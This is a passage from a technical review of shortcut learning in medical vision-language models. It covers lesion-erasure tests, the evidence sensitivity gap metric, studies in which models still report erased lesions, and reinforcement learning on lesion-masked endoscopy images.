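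It is also unclear what "simpler" means for an endoscopic image. Theorem 1 uses a complexity measure without defining it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from a VLM. A background cue such as bubbles may well be simpler than the texture of an early tumour, but the look of images from one hospital's scanner might be more complex than a large red ulcer.

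Still, some features of real fine-tuning make the theorem's conclusion more plausible than its proof. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned for 400 steps with 128 examples each, so the model saw each of the 19,736 training images about two and a half times. We can learn little about such a short run from results about unlimited training. The early phase, in which the model learns the stronger cue first, may matter more. We can't apply the step counts from the two-number example here, because the model, the learning rate and the data are different.

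Freezing the image encoder can also favor background cues. If the encoder represents bubbles strongly and an erosion faintly, that imbalance remains in the visual tokens throughout training. The language model's adapters can still learn to amplify the faint signal, so a shortcut isn't certain.

The example began with zero weights, but a pretrained VLM may already recognise a polyp, which would make it easier to learn to use the lesion. It may equally have a language prior that links certain diagnoses to capsule endoscopy, which would favour the background cue.

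The optimiser may also matter. Zheng and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Soudry and colleagues note that such methods change the bias of gradient descent, so their theorem doesn't carry over directly. In a synthetic test in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a three-layer network relied less on a simple spurious feature when trained with Adam than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. However, switching to Adam made no difference in the toy problem in *Gradient Starvation*, and Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers.

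The order in which a model learns features depends on the optimization method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) proves that in a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns strong components before weak ones, while spectral gradient descent learns them all at the same speed. The paper warns that learning them at the same speed may not protect against shortcuts, since faster learning could also increase reliance on spurious features.

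### Why written reasoning doesn't remove the incentive

Each training answer in CogAlign describes the location and imaging conditions, then the shape and colour of any lesion, then its surface and blood vessels, before giving a diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro drafted these descriptions and human experts reviewed them. Zheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on such answers makes the model derive its diagnosis from the description instead of directly from the image.

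Supervised fine-tuning can preserve a shortcut even when the model describes the image before giving a diagnosis, because the loss doesn't measure which image features led to either one. If bubbles accompany erosions in the training images, a model can learn to write "superficial mucosal disruption" whenever it detects bubbles, which moves the shortcut to an earlier part of the answer.

The first part of the answer might even make a shortcut easier. In it, the model describes the organ and the imaging conditions, and the language model can then use this description to guess the likely disease.

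The descriptions do push the model somewhat towards using the lesion. Two polyps with the same label can differ in size, colour and surface, and a background cue that predicts only the label can't predict these differences. To get a low loss on the descriptions, the model has to use the lesion or memorise the image. How much this helps depends on how specific the descriptions are, because the label alone is enough to predict a phrase that fits most polyps.

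Zafar and colleagues tested whether models that describe an image also use it to choose their answers. They gave 400 medical questions to three versions of one VLM, the original and two further trained with reinforcement learning. The models described something visual in 68% to 74% of their answers. In 38% to 43% of all answers, they did so but chose the same option when the researchers substituted a different image. Some of these cases are harmless, since the same answer can be correct for two images. Still, the results show that visual language is weak evidence of image use. We can't infer from them whether CogAlign's descriptions reflect image use, because none of the three models had been through the kind of fine-tuning that Zheng and colleagues used.

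### Measurements of fine-tuned models

There is more theory than direct measurement of what fine-tuning does to an existing shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray network and found an attention head, a component that selects which parts of an image to combine, that responded to corner annotations in 123 of the 200 images tested. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, the head still responded to the annotations in 121 of those 123 images.

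They also fine-tuned only the last two layers, after which 122 remained. That result is less informative because the head is in layer 8, which this fine-tuning wouldn't change in a standard twelve-layer network. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning may strengthen the shortcut, since the overall rate rose to 62.5%, but with about 200 images that is an increase of two images. The evidence that the shortcut persists is much clearer than the evidence that it strengthens. However, it only shows where one head attends, and the network's diagnosis might depend on that head a lot or hardly at all.

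Zheng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models by adding artificial spots to the images to imitate bubbles and reflections. Accuracy fell sharply in the models whose only fine-tuning was supervised, which they take as a sign that these models had overfitted to the background. But a spot can also cover part of the lesion, which would lower the accuracy of even a model that relied entirely on the lesion.

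## How can erasing a lesion show what a model relies on?

Most edits to an image change more than one thing, as the artificial spots did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. To find out whether a model relies on the lesion, researchers need one edit that removes the lesion and as little else as possible, and a second that shows the effect of the editing itself.

### Replacing the whole image

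The simplest test is to take the image away. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* kept each question fixed and removed the X-ray, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. If a model's answers never change, it isn't using the image, but a changed answer is harder to interpret because the model may only be responding to the lack of an X-ray. Given noise or the cat, three of the models answered "No" whenever they answered. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, all on questions where "No" was right.

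A blank image removes the background along with the lesion, so it can't show whether a model relies on a background cue. When Gurram and colleagues gave nine commercial VLMs a plain grey image, every response was a request for a better image. The same models reported the finding on 42% to 57% of the images from the same cases with the lesion erased.

Shuffling cuts the image into tiles and rearranges them, which breaks up the anatomy but keeps the colours and textures. A lesion small enough to fit inside one tile stays intact, so a model that gives the same answer after shuffling could be relying on either the lesion or the background.

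Swapping in another patient's image keeps the input realistic. For each question, the chest X-ray audit swapped in one image with the same label and one with the opposite label. Of the answers Qwen3-VL-32B originally got right, 25.7% changed after a same-label swap and 48.4% after an opposite-label swap. This 22.7-point difference shows that its answers partly follow the label. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 13.6% and 15.0%, so its answers changed about as often whether or not the label did.

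But the second patient also has a different body, and perhaps a different ward and scanner. A model that detects pneumothorax by looking for a chest drain would do well on this test, because drains are usually more common in X-rays labelled with pneumothorax. In the audit, the four systems that used the image had differences of 23 to 42 points overall, but only 16 to 34 on questions where all three X-rays had the same view (the direction of the beam). The view may have helped them, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

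### Covering or filling one region

The same audit blacked out the region that radiologists had marked and, as a control, a region of the same size elsewhere. A blur is less conspicuous than a black rectangle, but it can leave the position, colour and rough outline of a large lesion visible. Filling the region with its average colour removes the outline and leaves a flat patch.

Lu, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs*, use both a blur and an average fill, and measure how much each lowers the log-probability of the model's original answer:

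$$\mathrm{CE} = \log p(\hat y \mid x, q) - \log p(\hat y \mid x_{\text{occ}}, q)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the answer to question $q$ on the original image $x$, and $x_{\text{occ}}$ is the image with the region covered. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still "yes", but CE is 0.41. CE can therefore detect partial reliance that would not show up in a count of changed answers. A region scores lower if the two coverings give different results, because the covering itself may then have caused the change.

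Lu and colleagues use the scores to choose a region that steers the model's answers. In a test with one model and one dataset, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower when they used only one of the two coverings. This supports using both, but it doesn't show that the model had relied on the chosen region.

Inpainting replaces the region with plausible tissue. Gurram and colleagues used LaMa, a neural network that fills in missing parts of images, for their main erasures. They repeated part of the test with other tools, including TELEA, an older algorithm that spreads the surrounding pixels inwards.

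### Editing with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. To edit an existing X-ray, researchers add noise to it and have the model remove that noise guided by a new description, such as one of a normal chest. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) adds two masks. Inside the "edit" mask, the model follows the new description, and inside the "keep" mask, the program restores the original content after every step. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which prevents visible borders.

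Placing the edit mask over a pneumothorax and the keep mask over the chest drain produced 628 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set had only 16 such images. A classifier trained on data in which almost every drain came with a pneumothorax was 93.3% accurate on real test images and 17.9% accurate on the edited ones. It still reported a pneumothorax on most of those.

Poor edits that left the pneumothorax visible would give the same result. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on another dataset and taught it to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. It was 93.7% accurate on real images and 81.7% on edited ones, so most edits must have removed the signs that this classifier uses. Its errors on the other 18% could come from failed edits or from the classifier still relying partly on drains.

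Without masks, an edit can remove the shortcut along with the disease. In examples from the same paper, an earlier text-only method removed the drain together with the pneumothorax, the same problem as the vanishing pacemakers described earlier. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, also edit by text alone, but they show examples in which the disease disappears and the devices stay. They judged the edits by how much a classifier's prediction and the pixels changed, and neither measure can establish that a radiologist would no longer see the disease. Their comparison with an older method is also weak, because they scored the two methods with different classifiers.

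Masks are unsuitable for edits that affect the whole image, such as changing the patient's age or the view. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) instead give the generator explicit values for view, sex, age and pleural effusion. They check that it returns the original image when no value is changed, and when a value is changed and then changed back. They also use classifiers to check whether the requested attribute changed and the others stayed the same.

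After the X-rays were edited to change the view, the view classifier's output matched the new view on 99.6% of images, but the effusion classifier's output matched the original label on only 72.6%. The edits may have altered the effusion, or the effusion classifier may also make many mistakes on unedited X-rays. A masked edit to a small lesion with a known outline leaves less room for this doubt.

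### Four views and one question

Gurram and colleagues tested models on 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy, brain MRI, breast ultrasound, chest X-ray, and mixed CT and MRI images. Each of the 219 cases with a lesion had three main views: the original image, one with the lesion erased, and a control image edited only outside the lesion. The other 288 cases were unedited images without a lesion, used to measure how often a model reports a finding that isn't there. The question was the same for every view of a case, so its wording can't explain differences between a model's answers.

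The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is the share of erased images on which a model denies the finding, minus the same share for control-edited images. Both "absent" answers and referrals of undecided cases count as denials. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images, denied the finding on 198 of the 219 erased images (90.4%) and 32 of the 219 control-edited ones (14.6%). Its ESG is 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758, with a 95% interval of 0.701 to 0.815.

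The table compares this result with five imaginary models that each follow a simple rule. "Lesion images correct" is the share of original and control-edited images on which the model reports the finding.

| Model | Denied after erasure | Denied after control edit | ESG | Lesion images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "present" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Always answers "absent" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
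| Answers "absent" on any edited image | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Uses only a background cue that is always there | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Uses only the lesion and never errs | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| MedScope-4B | 90.4% | 14.6% | 0.758 | 84.9% |

The ESG can distinguish a model that uses the lesion from one that uses the background, which accuracy on lesion images can't do. But two models with the same ESG can fail in different ways. A model that finds only half of the lesions and reports no lesion in any erased image has an ESG of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. So does a model that finds every lesion but still reports one in half of the erased images. The first would miss half of the patients with a lesion, while the second often relies on something outside the lesion region. Gurram and colleagues therefore report accuracy on lesion images beside the ESG.

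The share of erased lesions that a model still reports can be just as misleading on its own. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported only 5.5% of erased lesions, fewer than MedScope-4B did, but it was correct on 14.4% of lesion images.

### Can a model detect the edit?

A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing scores zero only if it responds the same way to both kinds of edit. Gurram and colleagues therefore removed views until a texture classifier could barely tell erasures from control edits (AUC 0.56 on the main test). The edits were still detectable, since a network trained to tell control-edited images from unedited ones, both with the lesion intact, reached an AUC of 0.83.

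The two edits also differ in location, since the erasure always lies on the lesion and the control edit never does. A model could learn to answer "absent" when it detects editing near something suspicious. To test this, the researchers edited a ring around the intact lesion. They used an early version of MedScope-4B and 143 lesions that it had found in the original images. With LaMa, it denied:

- 4.2% of the lesions after an edit elsewhere
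- 7.7% after the ring edit
- 19.6% after they erased half of the lesion
- 86.7% after they erased all of it

With the lesion pasted back into the erased image, the model denied it in only 7.0% of cases. So with this tool, the answer changed mainly because the lesion was missing.

The results with TELEA, which the model had not seen in training, were less clear. The model reported 20.3% of the intact lesions as absent after a ring edit and 12.6% after an edit elsewhere. The effect was strongest in chest X-rays, where the model reported 12 of 17 lesions as absent after the ring edit. Nobody checked whether the ring had damaged these lesions, some of which may have been small.

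The choice of tool can also affect models that weren't trained on edited images. On 125 cases, Google's gemini-4-argon reported 32.8% of the lesions that LaMa had erased but only 8.8% of those that TELEA had erased. Its ESG hardly changed (0.536 and 0.560), presumably because TELEA edits made it less likely to report intact lesions too. Without the control edit, the model would have appeared to rely on the lesion much more with TELEA than with LaMa.

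MedScope-4B still reported the finding in 16.2% of the images where the erasure was hard for an edit detector to spot, but in only 2.8% of the others. Either the model partly relied on traces of editing, or the hard-to-spot erasures left more of the lesion in place.

### What doctors saw in the erased images

Even a seamless edit can leave secondary signs of the disease, such as displaced tissue around a brain tumour (mass effect) or the dark shadow a breast mass can cast in an ultrasound image.

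Gurram and colleagues asked specialists to read 212 images without labels. The readers knew the study was about automatically edited images, but not which images were edited. For each image, they answered the clinical question and said whether it looked edited. Two specialists had finished by the version of the paper dated 1 December 2026. One is a radiologist with 8 years of practice, and the other is a gastroenterologist with 20 years who is also a co-author. The results below count only the gastroenterologist's answers on colonoscopy images and only the radiologist's on all other images.

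The specialists still saw the finding on 16 of the 36 LaMa erasures and on 17 of the 36 Stable Diffusion erasures. Both tools therefore failed the criterion the researchers had set in advance, which was that the upper 95% limit for this share be at most 10%. With 36 images, a tool could meet that criterion only if the specialists saw the finding on none of them.

The specialists also saw a finding on 5 of the 36 unedited lesion-free images, so some of these readings could be ordinary false alarms. But the rate for the LaMa erasures was about 30 percentage points higher. The obvious explanation is that remnants of the lesion or secondary signs were still visible. The background may also have influenced the readers, because the lesion-free images came from other cases and sometimes showed other parts of the body. In colonoscopy, for example, the lesion-free training images all showed normal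 landmarks such as the caecum.

In an earlier round, two trainee physicians both saw the finding on 13 of 32 images where LaMa had erased the lesion. Their answers are harder to use because they reported findings in 36% of readings of lesion-free images and 55% of readings of erased images. Neither the trainees nor the specialists were good at telling which images had been edited.

The nine commercial models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 LaMa erasures where the specialists had not seen it, compared with 64.6% on the 16 that the specialists had rejected. Leftover evidence could therefore explain part of the models' answers, but probably not all of them.

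This result is provisional. It rests on 20 images and one specialist per image type, and the researchers set the threshold for this analysis only after the radiologist had finished. A similar analysis of the 10 erasures on which neither trainee saw the finding gave 26% (interval 10% to 42%) and missed the threshold set in advance. The specialist round stays open until a second radiologist has read all the images or until 10 January 2027.

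### Which findings can an edit remove?

Erasure works best for focal findings, such as polyps, because a mask can enclose them. When preparing the training and validation data, Gurram and colleagues left out 623 diffuse findings on chest X-rays and 88 breast lesions that were too large to erase. On 20 X-rays with the hazy, widespread changes of COVID-19, MedScope-4B had an ESG of only 0.05. The model may have ignored the erased region, or enough disease may have remained outside the mask for "present" to be correct.

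A pneumothorax is also difficult to erase, because removing it means drawing new lung. Radiologists recognise it by a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung and by the missing lung markings beyond the line. A tool that fills the region to match its surroundings may not draw those markings. The diffusion edits in *RadEdit* may be better suited to the task, but the evidence for them comes from a classifier, not from radiologists.

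In 105 of the 219 lesion cases, the question was general, such as "Is there an abnormality?" For these questions, "yes" can still be correct after a perfect erasure if the image shows another abnormality. The other 114 questions named the finding, which avoids this problem.

### Pairs of unedited images

Comparing unedited images of the same patient with and without the finding avoids traces of editing and remnants of an incompletely erased lesion. Gurram and colleagues took 103 such pairs from colonoscopy videos in the REAL-Colon collection. Each pair has one frame with a polyp and one without, taken 10 to 30 seconds before or after the polyp was in view. The question for both frames was whether there was a polyp.

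Google's gemini-4-argon denied a polyp on 78.6% of the polyp-free frames and on 32.0% of the polyp frames, so its natural ESG was 0.466.

These pairs are less controlled than edited images because the camera moves between the two frames, and the lighting and bowel cleanliness can change. If an instrument tends to appear when a polyp is in view, a model that relies on the instrument could get a positive natural ESG.

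When the researchers chose polyp-free frames closer in time to the polyp, which should make the backgrounds more alike, gemini-4-argon's natural ESG fell to 0.333 on the 96 available pairs. The model may have relied partly on the background in the original pairs. But frames close to a polyp are also more likely to show part of it, in which case "present" would be the correct answer.

The labels are imperfect too. REAL-Colon marks only the polyps that doctors removed, so a "polyp-free" frame can contain a small polyp that they left in place. In LDPolypVideo, a second collection of colonoscopy videos that the researchers used, the polyp-free frame could be as few as 5 frames from one showing a polyp, so it might still show part of it.

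Few datasets mark a finding frame by frame, so this test is mostly limited to colonoscopy. The researchers also tried chest X-rays of the same patient from different visits, using labels that software extracted from the reports. If a patient receives a chest drain between visits, the shortcut changes along with the disease.

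## What do current models answer once the lesion is gone?

Commercial vision-language models often still report a lesion after it has been erased from the image. In the main test by Gurram and colleagues, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that showed a lesion, but they also reported the lesion on 41.1% to 61.6% of the 219 images from which it had been erased. Their ESGs ranged from 0.269 to 0.470.

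All the models received the same instructions, including "Never report a finding you cannot see." They could enlarge a region or adjust the contrast up to three times before answering. The table shows six of the nine commercial models and four of the six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). Lingshu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision were built for medicine.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions reported | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
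|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-argon (Google) | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 (Anthropic) | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| claude-opus-5-5 (Anthropic) | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| gpt-6.1-sol (OpenAI) | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| gpt-6-astra (OpenAI) | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| gemini-3.8-flash (Google) | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Lingshu-7B | 52.7% | 32.0% | 12.5% | 0.416 |
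| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 0.297 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.4% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 0.283 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 49.8% | 30.1% | 22.9% | 0.265 |

The nine commercial models differ by less than 6 percentage points in accuracy on lesion images but by about 20 on images with the lesion erased, so accuracy on lesion images would not have revealed the problem. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

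Medical training didn't clearly help. Lingshu-7B has the second-highest ESG in the table, but it was correct on only about half of the lesion images. MedGemma 1.5 4B was correct on 67.4% of the lesion images, but it also reported 54.3% of the erased lesions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, reported few erased lesions but was wrong on almost half of the images with intact lesions. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision never used the required answer format, so the researchers interpreted their free-text replies, which makes the comparison with the commercial models less exact.

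On four datasets outside the main test, gemini-4-argon, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6-astra were correct on 94.5% to 96.6% of lesion images and still reported 53.8% to 66.4% of the lesions after they were erased. On another four datasets, they reported 31.5% to 42.3% of the erased lesions.

Together, the nine models still reported 45% of erased polyps in colonoscopy, 60% of erased findings on chest X-rays and 71% of erased masses in breast ultrasound. On chest X-rays, claude-opus-5-5 had an ESG of −0.05, so erasing the finding made it no more likely to answer "absent" than editing elsewhere did. In 36 more chest X-ray cases from new patients, the same three models had ESGs between 0 and 0.083.

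Incomplete erasure may partly explain an ESG near zero, so the score doesn't show that a model ignores the marked region entirely. The radiologist who checked a sample still saw the finding on 10 of 17 erased chest X-rays. In breast ultrasound, a general tendency to report masses seems to be part of the explanation. gpt-6-astra reported 83% of the erased masses, but it also reported a mass on 60% of the lesion-free images, though there were only 15 of these.

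### Does the question alone produce the answer?

None of the nine models reported the finding on a plain grey image, so the wording of the question alone was not enough to produce a "yes". When the same question was paired with a lesion-free image of a different imaging type, the models reported the finding at most 2.1% of the time and usually responded with a request for a better image.

A language prior could still play a part when the image matches the question. A model might recognise a colon, read the word "polyp" and answer "yes". If the prior were the only cause, the model should answer "yes" about as often on ordinary lesion-free images as on erased ones, but every commercial model reported far more findings on the erased images.

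This comparison is imperfect because the lesion-free images sometimes show other parts of the body, and leftover traces of the lesion could raise the rate on erased images. Such traces are less of a problem in the 20 erasures on which the specialists had not seen the finding. The nine models' rate on those images was 43.3%, compared with 15.8% (95% interval 9.3% to 22.2%) on 31 lesion-free images that specialists had confirmed. Neither gemini-4-argon nor claude-sonnet-5-5 reported anything on those 31 images, but they reported the finding on 5 and 7 of the 20 erasures, respectively.

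The 20 accepted erasures include some for which the specialist answered "cannot tell" rather than "no". On the 15 where the specialist answered "no", the nine models still reported the finding 37.8% of the time (interval 23.7% to 53.3%).

### Question wording, prompts and settings

Models reported erased lesions more often when the question was general than when it named the lesion. They reported the lesion on 44.8% to 70.5% of the images it had been erased from when asked a general question, and on 37.7% to 53.5% when asked about it by name. The difference was larger in colonoscopy, where the nine models reported, on average, 52.4% of 59 erased polyps when asked a general question and 26.9% of 24 when asked about polyps.

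The overall figures probably understate the effect of wording. Every breast ultrasound question named the finding, and breast ultrasound had the highest rate of erased-lesion claims. But the researchers didn't ask both kinds of question about the same image, so differences between the images may also contribute. More specific questions didn't always make the answer depend more on the lesion, either. For gemini-4-argon, the ESG was 0.439 with specific questions and 0.505 with general ones.

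Gurram and colleagues then varied the instructions and settings for three of the models on 150 cases. The table gives the share of erased lesions that each model reported.

| Condition | gemini-4-argon | claude-opus-5-5 | gpt-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 41.2% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Extra warning | 42.6% | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Extra warning and four solved examples | 36.8% | 52.9% | 38.2% |
| Highest reasoning setting | 39.7% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
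| Highest image resolution setting | 38.2% | Not run | 51.5% |
| Short prompt without tools | 52.9% | 38.2% | 66.2% |

The extra warning told the models that a question may name a finding that isn't in the image and that reporting such a finding is a serious error. One of the solved examples showed an image with its lesion erased, along with the correct answer. These examples helped gpt-6-astra most, but it still reported 38.2% of the erased lesions. More reasoning made little difference to any of the three. The researchers had shrunk every image to at most 768 pixels on its longer side, so the resolution setting couldn't restore the lost detail.

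The effect also appears with open-ended questions. In 36 of these cases, the researchers asked the models to describe any abnormal findings. One of the three models, gpt-6-astra, then judged from the text alone whether each description included the lesion. It counted the lesion as included for 69.4% to 86.1% of the original images and 38.9% to 52.8% of the images with the lesion erased.

### What in the image could cause it?

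Gurram and colleagues name four possible causes: the organ and surrounding tissue, an instrument in the picture, remains of the lesion, and the edit itself. Their tests don't identify which one is responsible, and the cause may differ from image to image.

Images of a lesion can differ from images of a healthy organ in more than the lesion itself. A doctor may have centred the camera on a polyp or moved an instrument towards it, and that composition remains after the polyp is erased. This would explain why models report more findings on erased images than on lesion-free ones. It would also be a background cue in the strict sense, but none of these tests removed only the instrument or replaced only the surrounding tissue.

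The edit could also look like a lesion. A model might mistake a smooth or smudged patch in a colon for an abnormality, especially when the question doesn't say which abnormality to look for. The control edit does little to rule this out, because the control image still contains the lesion and a model that makes this mistake would still answer correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the edit is not the main cause. When the researchers repeated the erasures with four tools, claude-opus-5-5 reported 41.6% to 56.8% of the erased lesions and gpt-6-astra reported 55.2% to 64.0%. Only gemini-4-argon's rate changed drastically between tools, with a low rate for TELEA. If visible editing caused the reports, we would also expect fewer of them on hard-to-detect erasures. That was true of gpt-6-astra (55.0% against 63.0%), but the other two models reported more lesions on these erasures. The hard-to-detect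 erasures may have left more of the lesion in place, so this result can't rule out either cause.

### What happens when researchers change the whole image or the text?

Earlier studies had already found correct answers that didn't depend on the right image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than two models with access to the X-rays, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8% because it answered "Yes" to almost everything.

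Giving equal weight to cases with and without the finding removes this advantage. The text-only model then scored 49.4% on questions about whether a finding was present, which is no better than chance, while the systems that used the image scored 62.3% to 68.5%. But when the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label, those systems repeated about half of the answers that had been correct for the original image.

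Blacking out the region that radiologists had marked changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used the image. Blacking out a similar region elsewhere changed 9.6% to 15.3%. The marked region therefore mattered, but most of the correct answers did not change when it was hidden.

Radiologists often kept their answers too. The researchers showed two of them 100 X-rays with a finding. When a black rectangle hid the relevant part, the radiologists were asked to judge from the rest of the image. One changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13.3%. The three systems changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. A disease can leave signs outside the marked region, and one of the radiologists considered only half of the marked boxes accurate. So a model that keeps its answer when the lesion is covered isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

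Multiple-choice questions give a model more text to work with. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from cases published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Many of these cases were evidently solvable from the written description.

They then selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Four of the models still answered 33.7% to 37.7% correctly without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. The wrong options seem to explain part of this accuracy. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the wrong options were now easy to rule out. If GPT-5 had simply memorised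 the correct diagnosis, it should have been able to pick it from the new list too. More likely, it inferred the answer from the original options or had memorised those options together with the answer.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a different option. GPT-5 answered 83.3% of the original questions and 51.7% of the altered ones correctly, and most other models' accuracy fell by a similar amount. The researchers see this as evidence that models associate particular images with particular answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. Because 51.7% is well above guessing, GPT-5 followed the new image in many cases.

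The text can also override what a model gets from the image. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) tested four models on 1,014 medical cases. The models' accuracy rose steadily as the text became more informative, whereas humans did not get better at interpreting the images. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis made the models much worse on cases they had solved from the image alone. For one model, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%, according to Gurram and colleagues. The models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama-3.2-90B and LLaVA-Med, so we can't infer from these results how current models would respond.

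### Why do some models answer without an image?

All nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested asked for a better image when given a grey one, but many models in the other studies answered without being given an image. The instructions probably explain much of this difference. Gurram and colleagues told every model it could ask for a better image if the one provided was unusable. The chest X-ray questions ended with an instruction to answer with one word, "Yes" or "No", and Gu and colleagues told the models to give only their chosen option.

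The chest X-ray audit tests this explanation by running the text-only version of MedGemma with and without the one-word instruction. The model answered all 452 questions about the marked findings with the instruction but none without it, mostly responding that it needed more information. A correct answer without an image can therefore be a guess caused by the prompt, and doesn't show that the model would ignore an image if it had one.

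The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models respond to them differently. Without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding despite the one-word instruction, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. In the study by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer.

The content of the question matters as well. Gurram and colleagues asked short questions with no patient history or list of diagnoses, so the text gave the models little basis for an answer. They suggest that both this and the option to ask for a better image explain their results, but they used one prompt for all the grey images, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The models also differed between the studies.

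### Why this isn't a clinical error rate

The erased-lesion rate measures how often a model's answer stays the same after software fills in the lesion region. A model that reports 50% of erased lesions would not necessarily report a lesion in half of healthy patients, because patients' images don't normally contain a filled-in patch, and every erased image began as a picture of someone with a lesion. Some of the reports may also be correct, because signs of disease remain or the image shows another abnormality.

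A clinic would care more about false reports on unedited images. The nine models reported a finding on 9.0% to 30.9% of the 288 lesion-free images. Some of those reports may be correct, since at least seven models reported a finding on each of 26 images. The images also came from public datasets, where the mix of patients and findings may differ greatly from a clinic's.

When asked specifically about polyps in colonoscopy images, models may not report erased polyps much more often than they raise false alarms on ordinary frames without polyps. On unedited polyp-free frames from the REAL-Colon videos, gemini-4-argon, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6-astra reported a polyp at most 21% to 32% of the time. In the main test, models asked about polyps reported erased ones 26.9% of the time on average. This comparison is rough because the 26.9% figure rests on 24 polyps and averages all nine models, but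 it suggests that general questions account for much of the apparent excess over ordinary false alarms.

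## How does reinforcement learning with lesion-masked images work, and what did it gain?

Models often report a lesion that has been removed from the image. One possible remedy is to train them on such images and reward the answer "normal". Zheng and colleagues do this in CogAlign, where they first fine-tune a VLM on written diagnoses and then apply GRPO to endoscopic images, some with the lesion blurred out. The GRPO stage raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on model size. But the paper doesn't report a GRPO run without the blurred images or a test of the finished models on such images, so we don't know whether the models came to rely more on the lesion.

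### The images and their descriptions

Zheng and colleagues collected 24,515 images from five public sources (CrohnIPI, GastroVision, HyperKvasir, Kvasir-Capsule and the SEE-AI Project) and used 19,736 for training and 4,779 for testing. The labels cover 23 single diagnoses and 49 combinations. Judging by the reported percentages, 2,765 of the test images come from SEE-AI and 939 from Kvasir-Capsule. Both are capsule endoscopy collections, so more than three quarters of the test images are from capsule endoscopy.

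The researchers stratified the split, which normally means the training and test sets have the same mix of labels. The paper doesn't mention keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. This matters for capsule endoscopy because neighbouring video frames can look almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can get the answer right by recognising the same fold of tissue or the same bubbles.

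The source of an image can also be a cue. For example, all 235 test images with more than one diagnosis come from SEE-AI, so a model that recognises the look of SEE-AI images can use it to help predict the label. The pneumonia network gained the same kind of advantage by recognising Mount Sinai's X-rays. Because the test images come from the same five sources as the training images, this shortcut improves test scores too.

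Gemini 3 Pro drafted the three-part descriptions that the models learn to write, which is surprising because it got only 24.82% of the test diagnoses right. The paper doesn't report whether the prompt included the label or how many drafts failed the expert review. Without the label, the expert reviewers probably had to correct many drafts. If the label was included, Gemini could have described the typical features of such a lesion even when the image didn't show them. Any remaining errors affect both stages of training, because one of the GRPO rewards also uses these descriptions.

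### Turning a lesion image into a "normal" one

To make an erased image, a VLM first proposes a box around the lesion, and experts refine it. The result is a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the lesion region and 0 outside. The erased image is then

$$x_{\text{cf}} = x \odot (1-M) + \mathcal{G}(x,\sigma) \odot M$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\mathcal{G}(x,\sigma)$ is a blurred copy of the whole image. Outside the mask, the formula keeps the original pixels. Inside it, the formula takes the pixels from the blurred copy.

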